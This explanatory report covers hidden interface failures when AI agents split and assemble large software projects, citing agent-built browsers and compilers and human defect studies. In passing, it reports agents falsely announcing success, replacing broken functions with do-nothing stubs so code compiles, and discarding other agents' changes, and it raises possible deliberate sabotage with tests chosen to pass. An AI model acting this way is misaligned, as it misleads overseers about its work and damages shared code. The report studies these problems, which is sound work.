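# Hidden failures when AI agents split and assemble large software projects

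## How AI agents build projects too large for one context

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and taking in the results until it stops. During 2026 companies began giving agents entire software projects, some with a million or more lines of code. Projects of that size do not fit into an agent's context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time, and a new session starts with an empty context. Companies therefore split the work among many agents, or across many sessions of one agent, and put the parts together afterwards. The assembled program can then have a hidden failure, which is a defect that no check on the separate parts reveals.

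Agents use the same tools as human programmers. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change. Each recorded change is called a commit, and most programmers manage the repository with a program named Git. A branch is a separate line of changes that lets someone work without disturbing the others, and merging combines one branch with another. If two branches change the same lines in different ways, Git cannot combine them and reports a conflict. A pull request is a set of changes that its author submits for review before it joins the shared code. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with those the tests' author expected. Continuous integration is a service that automatically builds the project and runs the test suite whenever someone sends in a change.

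### Three arrangements

The simplest approach is to have one agent work through successive sessions. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, tests how large a program a single agent can rebuild without seeing the source code. The agent can only run the original program, read the documentation and compare outputs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, failing one of 2,001 tests. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help. Runs like these exceed the context, so Epoch AI uses compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary as the context fills up. Compaction resembles a hand-off, in which one agent or session stops and another continues from its files and notes. The agent that continues has to rediscover anything the files and notes leave out, or work without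 it.

In another arrangement, an orchestrator agent sees the whole task, divides it and gives the pieces to other agents, called workers. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI coding tool company Cursor, suspects that the advantage comes from how the agents use their context. He thinks single agents drift on long jobs because they have to hold the wider goal, their current position and the immediate detail all at once. On his account, an orchestrator that never writes code does not fill its context with detail, and a worker that never plans can use its whole context for one narrow piece. The drawback is that a worker has only its task description and whatever it finds in the files to work from.

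Agents can also work as peers on one repository, with no orchestrator and no agent responsible for the whole project. Each agent picks a task, makes its edits and merges the result. The agents learn about one another's work through the repository or a shared task list.

### Cursor's browser project

Lin's best-known project, a web browser in the programming language Rust, went through all of these arrangements in turn. It became public in January 2026. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarises an interview in which Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that he chose a browser because it is very large, public standards specify it closely, and anyone can see on the screen how well it works.

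In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with one agent, which wrote a detailed plan for a browser engine and which he repeatedly told to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the work, got stuck on difficult details and often stopped to announce success when it was far from finished. Lin then had the agent map the dependencies between tasks, and he manually started more agents on the tasks that could run in parallel. The work went faster, but the results were hardly better. The agents had no way to communicate or to comment on the project as a whole.

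The next approach used agents of equal rank. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to let only one agent at a time change the file, but Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents held the lock too long or never released it, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's team replaced the lock with a rule that any agent could read the file freely, but a write would fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it.

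The new rule was sturdier, but the project still stalled. Agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and never took on a feature from beginning to end. So the lock explains only part of the failure. Lin attributes the rest to the lack of hierarchy. His posts report observations from successive redesigns, without a controlled comparison, so this is only an informed interpretation.

Separating the roles worked better. Planners explored the code and created tasks. Workers each took one task, finished it and submitted the changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge, also an agent, decided whether the work should continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The first version had one planner, which laid out everything in advance, and an executor that led the workers. This system moved at the pace of the slowest worker and could not adjust when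 new problems turned up. Lin then gave the planning to the executor as well and dropped the judge. That agent had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review, merge and decide when the job was done. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the project complete too early.

The final design split the planning again. A root planner owns the entire task and writes no code. When its scope is too wide, it starts subplanners, which each own part of the task and can divide it further. Each worker edits its own copy of the repository, has no information about the larger system, and finishes by sending a single report to the planner that requested the work. The report covers what the worker did, its concerns and findings, and any departures from the plan. For a time, an integrator agent also checked quality and resolved conflicts before any work was merged.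 Lin removed it because it became a bottleneck when hundreds of workers had to go through it.

When Lin's team required every commit to be fully correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents attempted the same repair and got in each other's way. The team therefore let small errors into the shared code and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards, a decision that affects whether anyone can trust the parts. Lin says the error rate stayed steady, and he suggests that such a system needs a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and cleans it up before release.

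The run lasted close to a week and produced over a million lines in about 1,000 files. Lin told Willison that roughly 2,000 agents ran at the peak, about 300 per machine, and the repository reached nearly 30,000 commits.

The resulting browser partly worked. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which shares its title with Lin's post, reports that continuous integration was failing when the browser was announced and that the repository had no build instructions. Cursor fixed this within days. Willison then built the browser and found that pages were legible and mostly correct, though Google's search button had an enormous plus icon beside it and some quotation marks on his own site were misplaced. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because an agent had put it behind a switch while its engine was unfinished. Another agent could not wait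 for that engine and added an existing one, QuickJS, as a temporary substitute. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, called the system buggy and incomplete. Lin, who had never meant the browser for everyday use, wrote in July that it "fell far short of polished software". None of these accounts traces the visible glitches to their causes, so they don't show how many arose within one agent's work and how many arose where two agents' work was joined.

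### Larger projects since then

Cursor already had bigger runs in progress in January. d3dev's *Cursor*, a saved copy of Lin's first post, lists an Excel clone with 1.6 million lines of code and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million. Soon afterwards, Anthropic used agents to build a C compiler, which Willison (2026) treated as the counterpart of the browser.

The largest body of code reported since is probably ArtCraft, a set of free apps that imitate commercial software such as Adobe's Creative Suite. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a study by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, who examined the full history of the first thirteen apps. A small team started the apps with coding agents in the autumn of 2026, and hundreds of outside contributors then joined. Within six weeks, the seven apps of the first wave averaged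 about half a million lines, including tests, or roughly 3.5 million in total. The two largest had about 900,000 lines each. These totals include the outsiders' code, so they are an upper limit on what the founding team's agents wrote.

Agent-built code has also gone into products with many users. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Brian Yang of OpenAI said the company built its ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. The work took six weeks, according to the talk's title.

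*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a fuller account of how Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, was moved from the language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and whose model, Claude, did the rewriting. The original had 535,496 lines. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days and 6,778 commits and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner set up loops that assigned the files to agents. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. All the agents followed a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Early on, several agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded changes that others were still making. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies.

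Two agents had reviewed every line of the new code before it went in, but none of it worked at that stage. Sumner had forbidden the agents to run the compiler while they translated because it was too slow. When they sorted out how about a hundred packages depended on one another, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared. Such errors are tedious but not hidden, because the compiler lists each one. Defects that compile are harder to find, and for those Sumner relied mainly on an existing test suite with over a million checks, which could test a program written in any language. The Rust version passed the suite on every platform before he merged it. Willison (2026) found evidence in July that his installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was running the new Bun, and Sumner and colleagues (2026) announced the stable release in *Bun 1.4* on 20 August.

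Line counts are a poor measure of how much a program does. In July, Lin reported on an older and a newer version of his system, which both used the same pair of models to rebuild the database SQLite from its documentation. Both rebuilds eventually passed the full test suite, but the older system's had 64,305 lines of engine code and the newer system's had 9,908.

### Hidden failures and their sources

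Suppose one agent writes the part of a shop's software that reads incoming orders, and another writes the part that prints invoices. The order parser returns prices in cents, so a $19.99 item comes out as 1999, but the invoice module treats its input as dollars. Both parts pass their own tests, because the parser's tests check for 1999, while the invoice module's tests supply 19.99 and check for $19.99. Once somebody joins the two parts, every invoice is 100 times too high, and the customer who bought the $19.99 item gets a bill for $1,999.

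The usual safeguards do not catch this mistake. The agents edited different files, so Git reports no conflict. In a language such as Python, both prices are plain numbers, so the program runs without an error message. Both test suites pass in continuous integration. More tests of either module alone would not help, since each module does what its author meant it to do. The fault lies in the interface, which is everything one part of a program relies on in another: names, the order of arguments, the shape of the data, units, errors and timing. A single test that followed an order through to the printed invoice would expose the mistake, if the test's author worked out the correct total independently.

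Perhaps nobody told the agents which unit to use, and each made a reasonable guess. Lin describes a larger version of this problem, which he calls split-brain design, in which two planners unaware of each other build the same concept in different ways. The people who write the instructions can also omit necessary information. Lin took for granted that the browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents gave enough weight to speed only after he added explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

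Careless work is another source. Here the unit is stated in a document the agent had, but the agent did not read or follow it. In the Bun project, Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, and agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, stand-ins that compile but do nothing useful. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the practice ended within hours. The two sources are not always easy to tell apart, since Sumner's instruction arguably left out the obvious condition that the functions should still work.

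The mismatch can also be sabotage. An agent that knows both units could deliberately write the wrong one and choose tests that pass anyway. Lin reports no such case in his two accounts of the browser project, but he doesn't describe looking for one either. After the SQLite runs, his team did read through the code for cheating and shortcuts.

Missing information, carelessness and intent to do harm can all produce the same faulty line of code, so reading the line does not reveal the cause. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the agent lacked the information, a written statement of the unit is enough. A careless agent may ignore that statement, so somebody has to check the code against it. If the agent meant to do harm, the tests it wrote are not evidence that its code is correct.

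## Where defects arise when human teams assemble software

Companies split large programs among human programmers for decades before they split them among agents, and several researchers counted the resulting defects. The most useful counts separate interface faults from implementation faults. An interface fault involves something a module uses from outside itself, such as another module's function or data, while an implementation fault lies wholly inside one module. The distinction matters because, as Perry (2010) explains in *Where Do Most Software Flaws Come From?*, separating a component's interface from its inner workings is one of the most useful ways to manage complexity.

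The mismatch between cents and dollars in the shop example is both an interface fault and a hidden failure, but some defects are only one or the other. The compiler usually reports an interface fault such as a call to a function that another module no longer has. A mistake inside a single module can stay hidden if that module's tests miss it. Counts of interface faults therefore indicate where to look for hidden failures, but do not measure how many there are.

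### How many faults involve interfaces

In *Software Errors and Complexity*, Basili and Perricone (1982) studied a NASA program of about 90,000 lines, mostly Fortran, for planning satellite missions. For 33 months the programmers recorded their changes on forms, and the project's supervisor checked and signed each form. The forms showed 215 errors in 96 of the 370 modules. In the version of the study published in 1984, interface faults were the largest class, at 39%.

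*An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (Perry and Evangelist, 1987) completed an analysis first published in part in 1985. It covered a large real-time system, one that must respond to events within set time limits, and found that 68% of the faults involved interfaces. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) surveyed one release of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of C. Interface faults accounted for 49% of the design and coding faults and 56% of the effort to fix them.

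All three studies used the same definition, so something else must explain the spread from 39% to 68%. The NASA program was a new application, while the AT&T release added 15 to 20% new code to an existing system. Perry and Stieg's figure of 49% also depends on how they sorted the faults. They asked programmers to choose one of 22 fault types, then classed each whole type as interface or non-interface. They counted error handling, resource allocation and the handling of data structures as interface types, although such faults can lie inside one module. Without those types, the interface share falls to about 41%. If all the faults labelled "other" involved interfaces, it rises to 55%. Perry and Stieg call their division rough, and they don't explain the gap between their figure and the earlier 68%.

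Changing the definition makes a bigger difference. Basili and Shull (2005), in *Evolving Defect “Folklore”*, compared the NASA results with several other collections of defect data, including Albert Endres's operating system data, published in 1975. Endres counted a defect as interface-related only if the repair changed more than one module.

| Data | Software | What makes it an interface fault | Share |
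|---|---|---|---|
| Endres, 1975 | Operating system | The repair changes several modules | 15% |
| Weiss, 1979 | Simulator of computer designs | The repair changes several modules | 6% |
| Basili and Weiss, 1981 | Requirements for aircraft flight software | The repair changes several modules | 15% |
| Basili and Perricone, 1984 | Satellite planning program | The module uses something outside itself | 39% |
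| Mashiko and Basili, 1997 | Four communication projects | Programmers must examine several modules | 40% |
| Perry and Evangelist, 1987 | Large real-time system | The module uses something outside itself | 68% |
| Perry and Stieg, 1992 | Later release of a very large real-time system | The module uses something outside itself | 49% |

Basili and Shull treat the 39% and 40% figures as comparable, because in both cases a programmer had to examine more than one module to understand the repair. The NASA program shows how much depends on the definition. Basili and Perricone report that programmers corrected 89% of its errors by changing a single module, so by Endres's test only 11% would be interface faults. (For that calculation they counted a mistake repeated in several places once, so the 11% and the 39% do not have quite the same base.)

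The fault in the shop's invoices would also fail Endres's test, because an agent could repair it with one line in the invoice module that divides the price by 100. However, the agent would also have to look at the order parser to know that the line was needed. The broader definition is more useful for anyone who splits work among agents, because a worker that has read only one module cannot recognise the fault.

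Making the modules smaller does not solve the problem. Basili and Shull found that the data did not support the common belief that small modules have the fewest defects. Endres found the same number of defects per line in small and large modules, and in the NASA program, larger modules were, within limits, less prone to faults. One plausible reason is that splitting the same program into more modules creates more interfaces between them.

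### What the AT&T survey found

The AT&T faults had already escaped several checks. Between three and fifteen colleagues reviewed each design, three to five reviewed the code, and programmers tested the small units. The company began recording each problem as a modification request only when later testing started, and Perry and Stieg sent questionnaires to the people responsible for each request when it was closed. The data therefore exclude faults that reviewers had caught earlier.

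The first questionnaire covered every request. Design and coding faults accounted for 28.8%, requirements for 4.9%, and tests and the test environment for 24.8%. Another 13.9% were duplicates, and 15.9% were misunderstandings of how the system was meant to work rather than faults. If the 49% share of interface faults among design and coding faults holds, about one request in seven concerned such a fault. System test, in which testers ran the whole system in a laboratory, found most of the design and coding faults, and tests of isolated portions found the next largest number. The staff also looked hardest during system test, so the timing alone does not prove that tests of the parts could not have found these faults.

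A second questionnaire asked about the design and coding faults in depth. These are the five most common types, along with two that concern coordination between programmers:

| Fault type | Meaning | Share of faults | Took six days or more to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal functionality | A module's own functions were inadequate or needed changes | 25.0% | 14% |
| Interface complexity | An interface was badly structured or incomprehensible | 11.4% | 27% |
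| Unexpected dependencies | The code depended on another part in a way nobody expected | 8.0% | 38% |
| Low-level logic | For example, a loop ended at the wrong point | 7.9% | 4% |
| Design or code complexity | The implementation was badly structured or incomprehensible | 7.7% | 39% |
| Change coordination | The programmer did not know of an earlier change, or relied on one still under way | 4.9% | 14% |
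| Concurrent work | The code depended unexpectedly on work in another release | 4.4% | 32% |

Interface complexity, unexpected dependencies, change coordination and concurrent work make up 28.7% of the design and coding faults. AT&T worked on several releases at once, so concurrent work needed its own category.

To compare repair effort, Perry and Stieg gave each fault a weight that roughly represents average days of work: 1 if the repair took less than a day, 3 for up to five days, 15 for up to thirty days and 30 for longer. Interface faults made up 49% of all faults but 56% of the weighted effort, so each one took about a third more effort on average than an implementation fault. Basili and Shull found no consistent pattern in the older data. Interface faults took relatively little effort to fix in Weiss's simulator but more in the flight software requirements.

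Interface faults were no harder to find than implementation faults in the AT&T survey. Programmers could reproduce 78% of the failures from unexpected dependencies at will, for example. Race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first, were much harder, and programmers could reproduce only 12% of those at will. The survey covered only faults that somebody had noticed and reported in a modification request, so it cannot show how hard it is to find hidden failures, where no tester recognises a wrong result as wrong. About 4% of all the requests concerned problems left over from earlier releases, so some faults had survived at least one full round of testing.

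### Causes and remedies

Perry and Stieg also asked for the underlying cause of each fault. The most common answer, at 25.2%, was an incomplete or missing design. Another 17.8% came from lack of knowledge, which the questionnaire defined as programmers not realizing that they needed to know something. Ambiguous designs caused 9.8%, earlier incorrect repairs 7.3%, and changes that programmers knew were wrong but submitted under pressure 6.8%. Respondents gave no underlying cause for 20.5%, often because the fault was a simple slip.

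Perry and Stieg's breakdown of causes by fault type implies that about 56% of the faults from incomplete or omitted requirements were interface faults. In that breakdown, this cause accounts for 5.4% of all faults, with 3.0 percentage points in interface types and 2.4 in implementation types. The share they report is 79.6%, which makes the connection with interfaces look especially strong but is probably a mistake. They would get 79.6% by counting internal functionality as an interface type, but they classify it as implementation everywhere else. For the other nine causes, the published shares match the breakdown to within a point.

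The correction weakens their conclusion that missing information leads mainly to interface faults and ambiguous information to implementation faults. Interface faults made up 49% of the whole sample, about 51% of the faults caused by incomplete designs, and 49% of those caused by lack of knowledge. Missing information was a leading cause of both interface and implementation faults. Interface faults were most clearly overrepresented among faults from changes submitted under pressure, at 63.1%. Such changes caused 21% of the unexpected dependencies, while incomplete designs caused 34% and lack of knowledge caused 18%.

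Respondents chose the measure that would have best prevented each fault. Interface faults made up 73.6% of the faults for which they chose a formal interface specification, which describes an interface in a precise notation. They made up only 33.1% of the faults for which respondents chose the enforcement of inspection guidelines and static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. General code checks and interface specifications therefore tend to address different faults, so a project needs both.

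However, respondents chose precise specifications as the way to prevent only about 11% of the interface faults, or 7.2% of all faults. They chose application walk-throughs, in which people informally trace how the program's processes and data affect one another, for about 24% of the interface faults. Walk-throughs also brought together people who knew different parts of the system, which may explain their appeal for problems that programmers didn't know to ask about. Respondents tended to choose formal methods for the faults that took longest to fix, so the 11% may understate how much effort specifications would save.

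Respondents answered from memory, between one and nine months after the repairs, and returned 68% of the questionnaires. Perry and Stieg discarded the answers in which respondents had little confidence, but management required the survey to be voluntary and anonymous and did not allow them to check any answers against the code. They also suspect that the order of the choices affected the answers, since respondents may have picked a general fault type near the top of the list when a more specific one further down applied. AT&T did not let them publish the number of faults. The broad pattern is more reliable than small differences between percentages.

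Checks on the NASA forms show that programmers can easily misjudge the cause of an error. The programmers initially attributed 2% of the errors to an earlier faulty correction, but the share rose to 6% after Basili and Perricone reviewed the forms for contradictions. They suspect that programmers often did not know that someone else's repair, perhaps months earlier, had caused the error they were fixing. Perry and Stieg had no comparable check, so their figure of 7.3% for earlier incorrect repairs may be too low.

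In other projects, many errors came from misunderstanding rather than poor coding. In the NASA satellite program, 48% of the errors came from incorrect or misinterpreted requirements or specifications, and Endres attributed 46% of the errors he studied to misunderstandings of the problem. More than half of the NASA specification errors were in modules the programmers had adapted from older systems. The algorithms were familiar, but the old specifications did not describe clearly enough how the modules would behave in their new setting.

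A review of a spacecraft project identified 130 root causes, most of which came from a poor understanding of the requirements or design of a function or interface (NASA, 2013). According to Packt's *Real-World Interfacing*, Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft found that misunderstood interface requirements and a lack of detailed requirements for robustness caused 44% of the safety-related errors. The 44% covers both causes, so it doesn't measure how many errors came from interface requirements alone.

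### Team structure as a predictor

If many faults come from what programmers did not know about one another's work, the way a company organises its programmers should affect where the faults occur. Conway (1968) gave an early version of this argument in *How Do Committees Invent?*. Two parts of a system can work together only if the groups that design them agree on an interface, which requires them to communicate. He concluded that any organisation will produce designs that copy its communication structure, an idea now known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

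Conway supported his law with an argument and examples. He later recalled, in a note on the law's history, that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The law describes the shape of a design, and a design that copies the organisation need not be defective. Problems arise when two parts depend on each other and the people writing them do not communicate.

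*Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (Herbsleb and Grinter, 1999) is a case study of a project whose programmers worked at several sites. Putting the components together was the hardest part. Documents and formal plans left gaps that people at a single site would normally have filled through casual conversation, which rarely happened between sites. Because it covers only one project, the study is better evidence of how such problems arise than of how common they are.

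In *The Influence of Organizational Structure On Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) used a much larger set of data, from Microsoft, to test whether the organisation behind each component of Windows Vista could predict which components would fail after release. Their measures included how many engineers had edited a component, how many of them had left, and how high in the hierarchy one had to go to find a manager whose staff had made most of the edits.

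According to a summary of the Vista results on Safari Books Online, 86.2% of the components that the organisational model marked as likely to fail did fail (its precision), and it marked 84.0% of the components that failed (its recall). A model based on the amount of code changed had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 79.9%, and one based on dependencies between components had 74.4% and 69.9%. A model based on test coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests run, had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of 54.4%, so it missed nearly half of the components that failed.

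These results do not prove that the organisation caused the failures. Difficult components may need more engineers and involve more departments, and they might fail just as often if one small team owned them. The results can still help someone decide where to test, since a component can deserve attention because of who worked on it, even when its code looks simple and its tests cover most of it.

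In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Windows Vista components built at several locations with components whose engineers worked in one place. They found a negligible difference in failures after release, and it shrank further when they allowed for the number of developers. Their result is compatible with Herbsleb and Grinter's, because a company can replace some casual contact with common tools, shared schedules and clear ownership. It suggests that distance harms software mainly by interfering with communication.

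*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) examined communication more directly, using a method that Cataldo and other colleagues had introduced in 2006. The method starts with a table A of which developers work on which files and a table D of which files depend on each other. Multiplying them as A × D × Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, gives a table of developers against developers. A large entry means that two developers work on many files that depend on each other, so they have a strong need to coordinate. The researchers then compare this table with records of who actually communicated.

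Suppose Ana writes the shop's order parser and Ben writes its invoice module. The invoice module depends on the parser's output, so the table's entry for Ana and Ben is above zero. If they never message each other about their work, the method records a gap. In two large projects at two companies, Cataldo and Herbsleb found that larger gaps were associated with more software failures. But the method can detect a need to coordinate only if the dependency appears in the data, and this weakness matters for hidden failures. If nobody has recorded that the invoice module relies on the parser's unit, the table may show no need for Ana and Ben to talk.

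### What carries over to agents

The percentages from human teams are poor estimates for agents, even where the causes are the same, because the interface share depends on the number of implementation faults. If agents made as many interface faults as the AT&T programmers but half as many implementation faults, the interface share would rise from 49% to about 66%. Modern compilers also reject some mismatches that a C compiler of the time would have accepted, as the 16,000 compiler errors in the Bun project illustrate.

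The problem of unstated assumptions should carry over from human teams to AI agents almost unchanged, as Cursor's split-brain designs suggest. Perry and Stieg's category of things a programmer did not know he needed to know also fits the workers in Cursor's final arrangement, who saw only their own tasks. Agents can search a repository much faster than people, but searching helps only if an agent suspects there is something to find.

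Unknown dependencies should carry over to agent projects for the same reason. The difficulty of adapting old modules should too, because agents also reuse code whose original setting they have not seen. Nagappan and his co-authors included engineers' departures among their warning signs, and the end of an agent's session is a close equivalent.

Schedule pressure is less certain to affect agents. An agent has no manager waiting for its work, and the human data does not show that a deadline in its instructions would affect it in the same way. But the AT&T category covered changes that programmers submitted knowing they were wrong, and agents can do that for other reasons. In the Bun project, agents replaced broken functions with stubs because Sumner had asked for code that compiled. A strict target may therefore produce some of the same faults as a deadline.

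Time zones and travel do not affect agents, but the loss of casual conversation does. Colleagues in one office learn each other's assumptions without planning to, while Cursor's workers report only to the planner that assigned their task. In that respect they resemble Herbsleb and Grinter's separated sites, even if they all run on the same machine. Their communication is easier to study than that of human teams, because an agent system can log every file a worker opens and every message it receives. The person in charge can then look for pairs of workers that edited dependent files without either seeing the other's code or a shared description of the interface.

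## Deciding where to split the work and specifying the interfaces

Every split creates at least one interface, so the surest way to avoid interface faults is to give the whole job to one agent. Companies split the work anyway because a project exceeds one agent's context or because they expect several agents to finish sooner, though recent experiments give little support for that expectation.

### Whether to split at all

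In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same models. In each team, an orchestrator divided the task among workers. Each worker edited its own copy of the repository and ran the relevant tests, and the orchestrator then merged the results. The tasks were to fill in empty functions in 16 Python libraries and to write code to reproduce 20 research papers. Teams had four workers for the libraries and two for the papers.

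| Task | Model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team | Team's cost relative to one agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 12 | 26 | 4.3 times |
| Libraries | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 13 | 32 | 2.8 times |
| Libraries | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 15 | 23 | 2.9 times |
| Papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 30 | 35 | 2.0 times |
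| Papers | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 42 | 51 | 2.4 times |
| Papers | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 20 | 24 | 1.7 times |

The teams scored higher in all six comparisons, although GLM 4.7's gain on the libraries could be due to chance. They were also slower every time. The workers ran in parallel, but their changes had to pass tests and enter the shared code one at a time.

Part of the gain may come from extra work. On the libraries, the Claude teams took 313 steps on average, while the single agents averaged 85 and were limited to 100. Doubling that limit to 200 hardly raised the scores and sometimes lowered them, so more steps alone probably don't explain the difference. But no single agent was allowed as many steps as the teams used.

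Splitting the work was wasteful when one agent could finish alone. A single Claude agent passed every test on three of the libraries. The teams did too, but they took two and a half to three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The libraries came with file names, function names and tests, so human programmers had already settled many of the interfaces.

In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents, usually four, build ten web applications from requirement documents that did not specify the interfaces. Each team had three rounds, with feedback from an automatic grader after each. Ren and colleagues tried ten ways of organising the teams but report no single-agent runs, so they can't show whether splitting the work was worthwhile.

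Parallel work does not always save much time. In the pipeline arrangement, an architect, a backend agent (handling data on the server), a frontend agent (building what users see) and a tester worked almost entirely in turn. With the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the pipeline took 111 minutes on average to reach its best round, compared with 83 minutes for agents that built separate features in parallel. With the smaller DeepSeek v4 Flash, the pipeline took 78 minutes and the parallel agents took 80. On both models, the average scores for the two arrangements differed by no more than a fifth of a point.

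When no agent is responsible for the whole, one agent's mistake can stop another's correct work from functioning. Ren and colleagues sorted 1,440 failed checks by cause. Login and permission errors accounted for 11.9%, and a further 11.0% failed because an earlier step, such as sending a friend request, did not work. In one run, a single broken step made 14 later checks impossible. A single agent can also break a login page, so splitting the work does not explain all of these failures.

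### Choosing the boundaries

The best-known rule for dividing a program comes from Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He recommended listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and giving each one a module that hides it from the other modules.

Parnas's example is a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists the versions alphabetically. Most programmers would divide it by processing step, with modules to read, shift, sort and print the lines and another to run them in turn. These modules all work directly on shared tables in memory. His alternative adds a module that stores the lines. The other modules call its functions to get a character or count the words, so the programmers writing them don't need to know how it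 stores anything.

Parnas then considered which modules would have to change if the designers reversed a decision:

| Decision | Modules affected, split by processing step | Modules affected, split by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Keep all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Pack four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keep an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
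| Sort the whole list at once | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

The table also counts shared assumptions, since anyone writing a module that depends on a decision has to know about that decision. Under the second division, the authors mainly have to agree on function names and parameters, so they can start working separately sooner. Parnas supported his rule with this example and student projects, but did not count faults.

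In the shop, agents might divide the work into reading orders, calculating tax, printing invoices and taking payments. All four modules would then depend on whether prices are in cents or dollars. Alternatively, one agent could write a money module that turns the text "$19.99" into an amount and has functions to add, tax and display amounts. The other agents would need to know how to call those functions, but not which unit the module stores.

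Splitting by file keeps agents from editing the same lines, but does not reduce the number of assumptions they share. The shop's two agents worked in different files and still used different units. Splitting a single file among agents can be worse. When Geng and Neubig used four workers on a library called simpy, each worker had its own files and the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight workers, the orchestrator gave several of them different functions in the same file, and the result passed 44.3%. Eight workers also did worse than four across all the libraries.

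Ren and colleagues compared three other ways to divide a project. Feature teams gave each agent one feature, including its data, server code and screens. Layer teams used separate agents for the frontend and backend. The pipeline divided development by stage.

| Project | By feature | By layer | By stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company asset management | 82.4 | 57.2 | 83.0 |
| Live online teaching | 75.1 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
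| Photo restoration | 76.7 | 62.6 | 58.7 |
| Online shop | 92.7 | 85.8 | 96.2 |
| Permission management | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Average of all ten projects | 82.5 | 76.9 | 81.9 |

The layer teams did worst on asset management, where a single operation has to update stored data, keep each organisation's records separate and add an entry to a log. No agent in a layer team owned a whole operation. The layer teams did best on permission management, which has a natural boundary between the settings screens and the service that answers permission queries.

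Each project score averages three models, mostly with one run per model, so the 25-point gap on asset management is more informative than the 2-point gap on permissions. The pipeline divides the development work over time, with each agent building on the finished work of the one before, which differs from the division Parnas criticised. The experiment does not test his rule either, because none of the ten arrangements assigned modules according to the design decision each one hides.

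### How detailed a specification has to be

Parnas wanted a data structure and all the functions that read or change it to stay in one module. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested what happens when two agents share such a structure. Each of its 51 tasks asked for a Python class, a unit of code that combines data with the functions that work on it. The two agents wrote alternate functions, then a program joined their code and ran the original tests.

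The two agents could not communicate with each other or see the code that sets up the class's data. Chacón Sartori told one to store collections as lists and the other to store them as dictionaries, which look up each entry by a key. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class, saw the setup code, and received no instructions about which data structures to use.

He prepared four versions of each specification. The first and fullest described every function, named the data structures and included examples of calls with their results. The second left out the examples. The third used short, abstract descriptions that did not name the data structures, and the fourth gave only the names of the functions and their parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each version once, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the experiment three times on 50 tasks.

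| Specification | Sonnet, one agent | Sonnet, two agents | Haiku, one agent | Haiku, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.6% | 58.2% | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| No examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 36.7% |
| Abstract descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Names and parameters only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 55.2% | 25.4% |

With Sonnet, removing detail from the specification lowered the average share of tests passed by 33 percentage points for the single agent and 34 for the pair. The pair scored about 30 points lower than the single agent at every level of detail, including the full specification.

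Some of that remaining gap came from the hidden setup code. In a further experiment with 50 tasks, Chacón Sartori showed the code to both agents and told them to keep it. With the full specification, the pair passed 70.8% of the tests and the single agent 88.4%, a gap of about 18 points.

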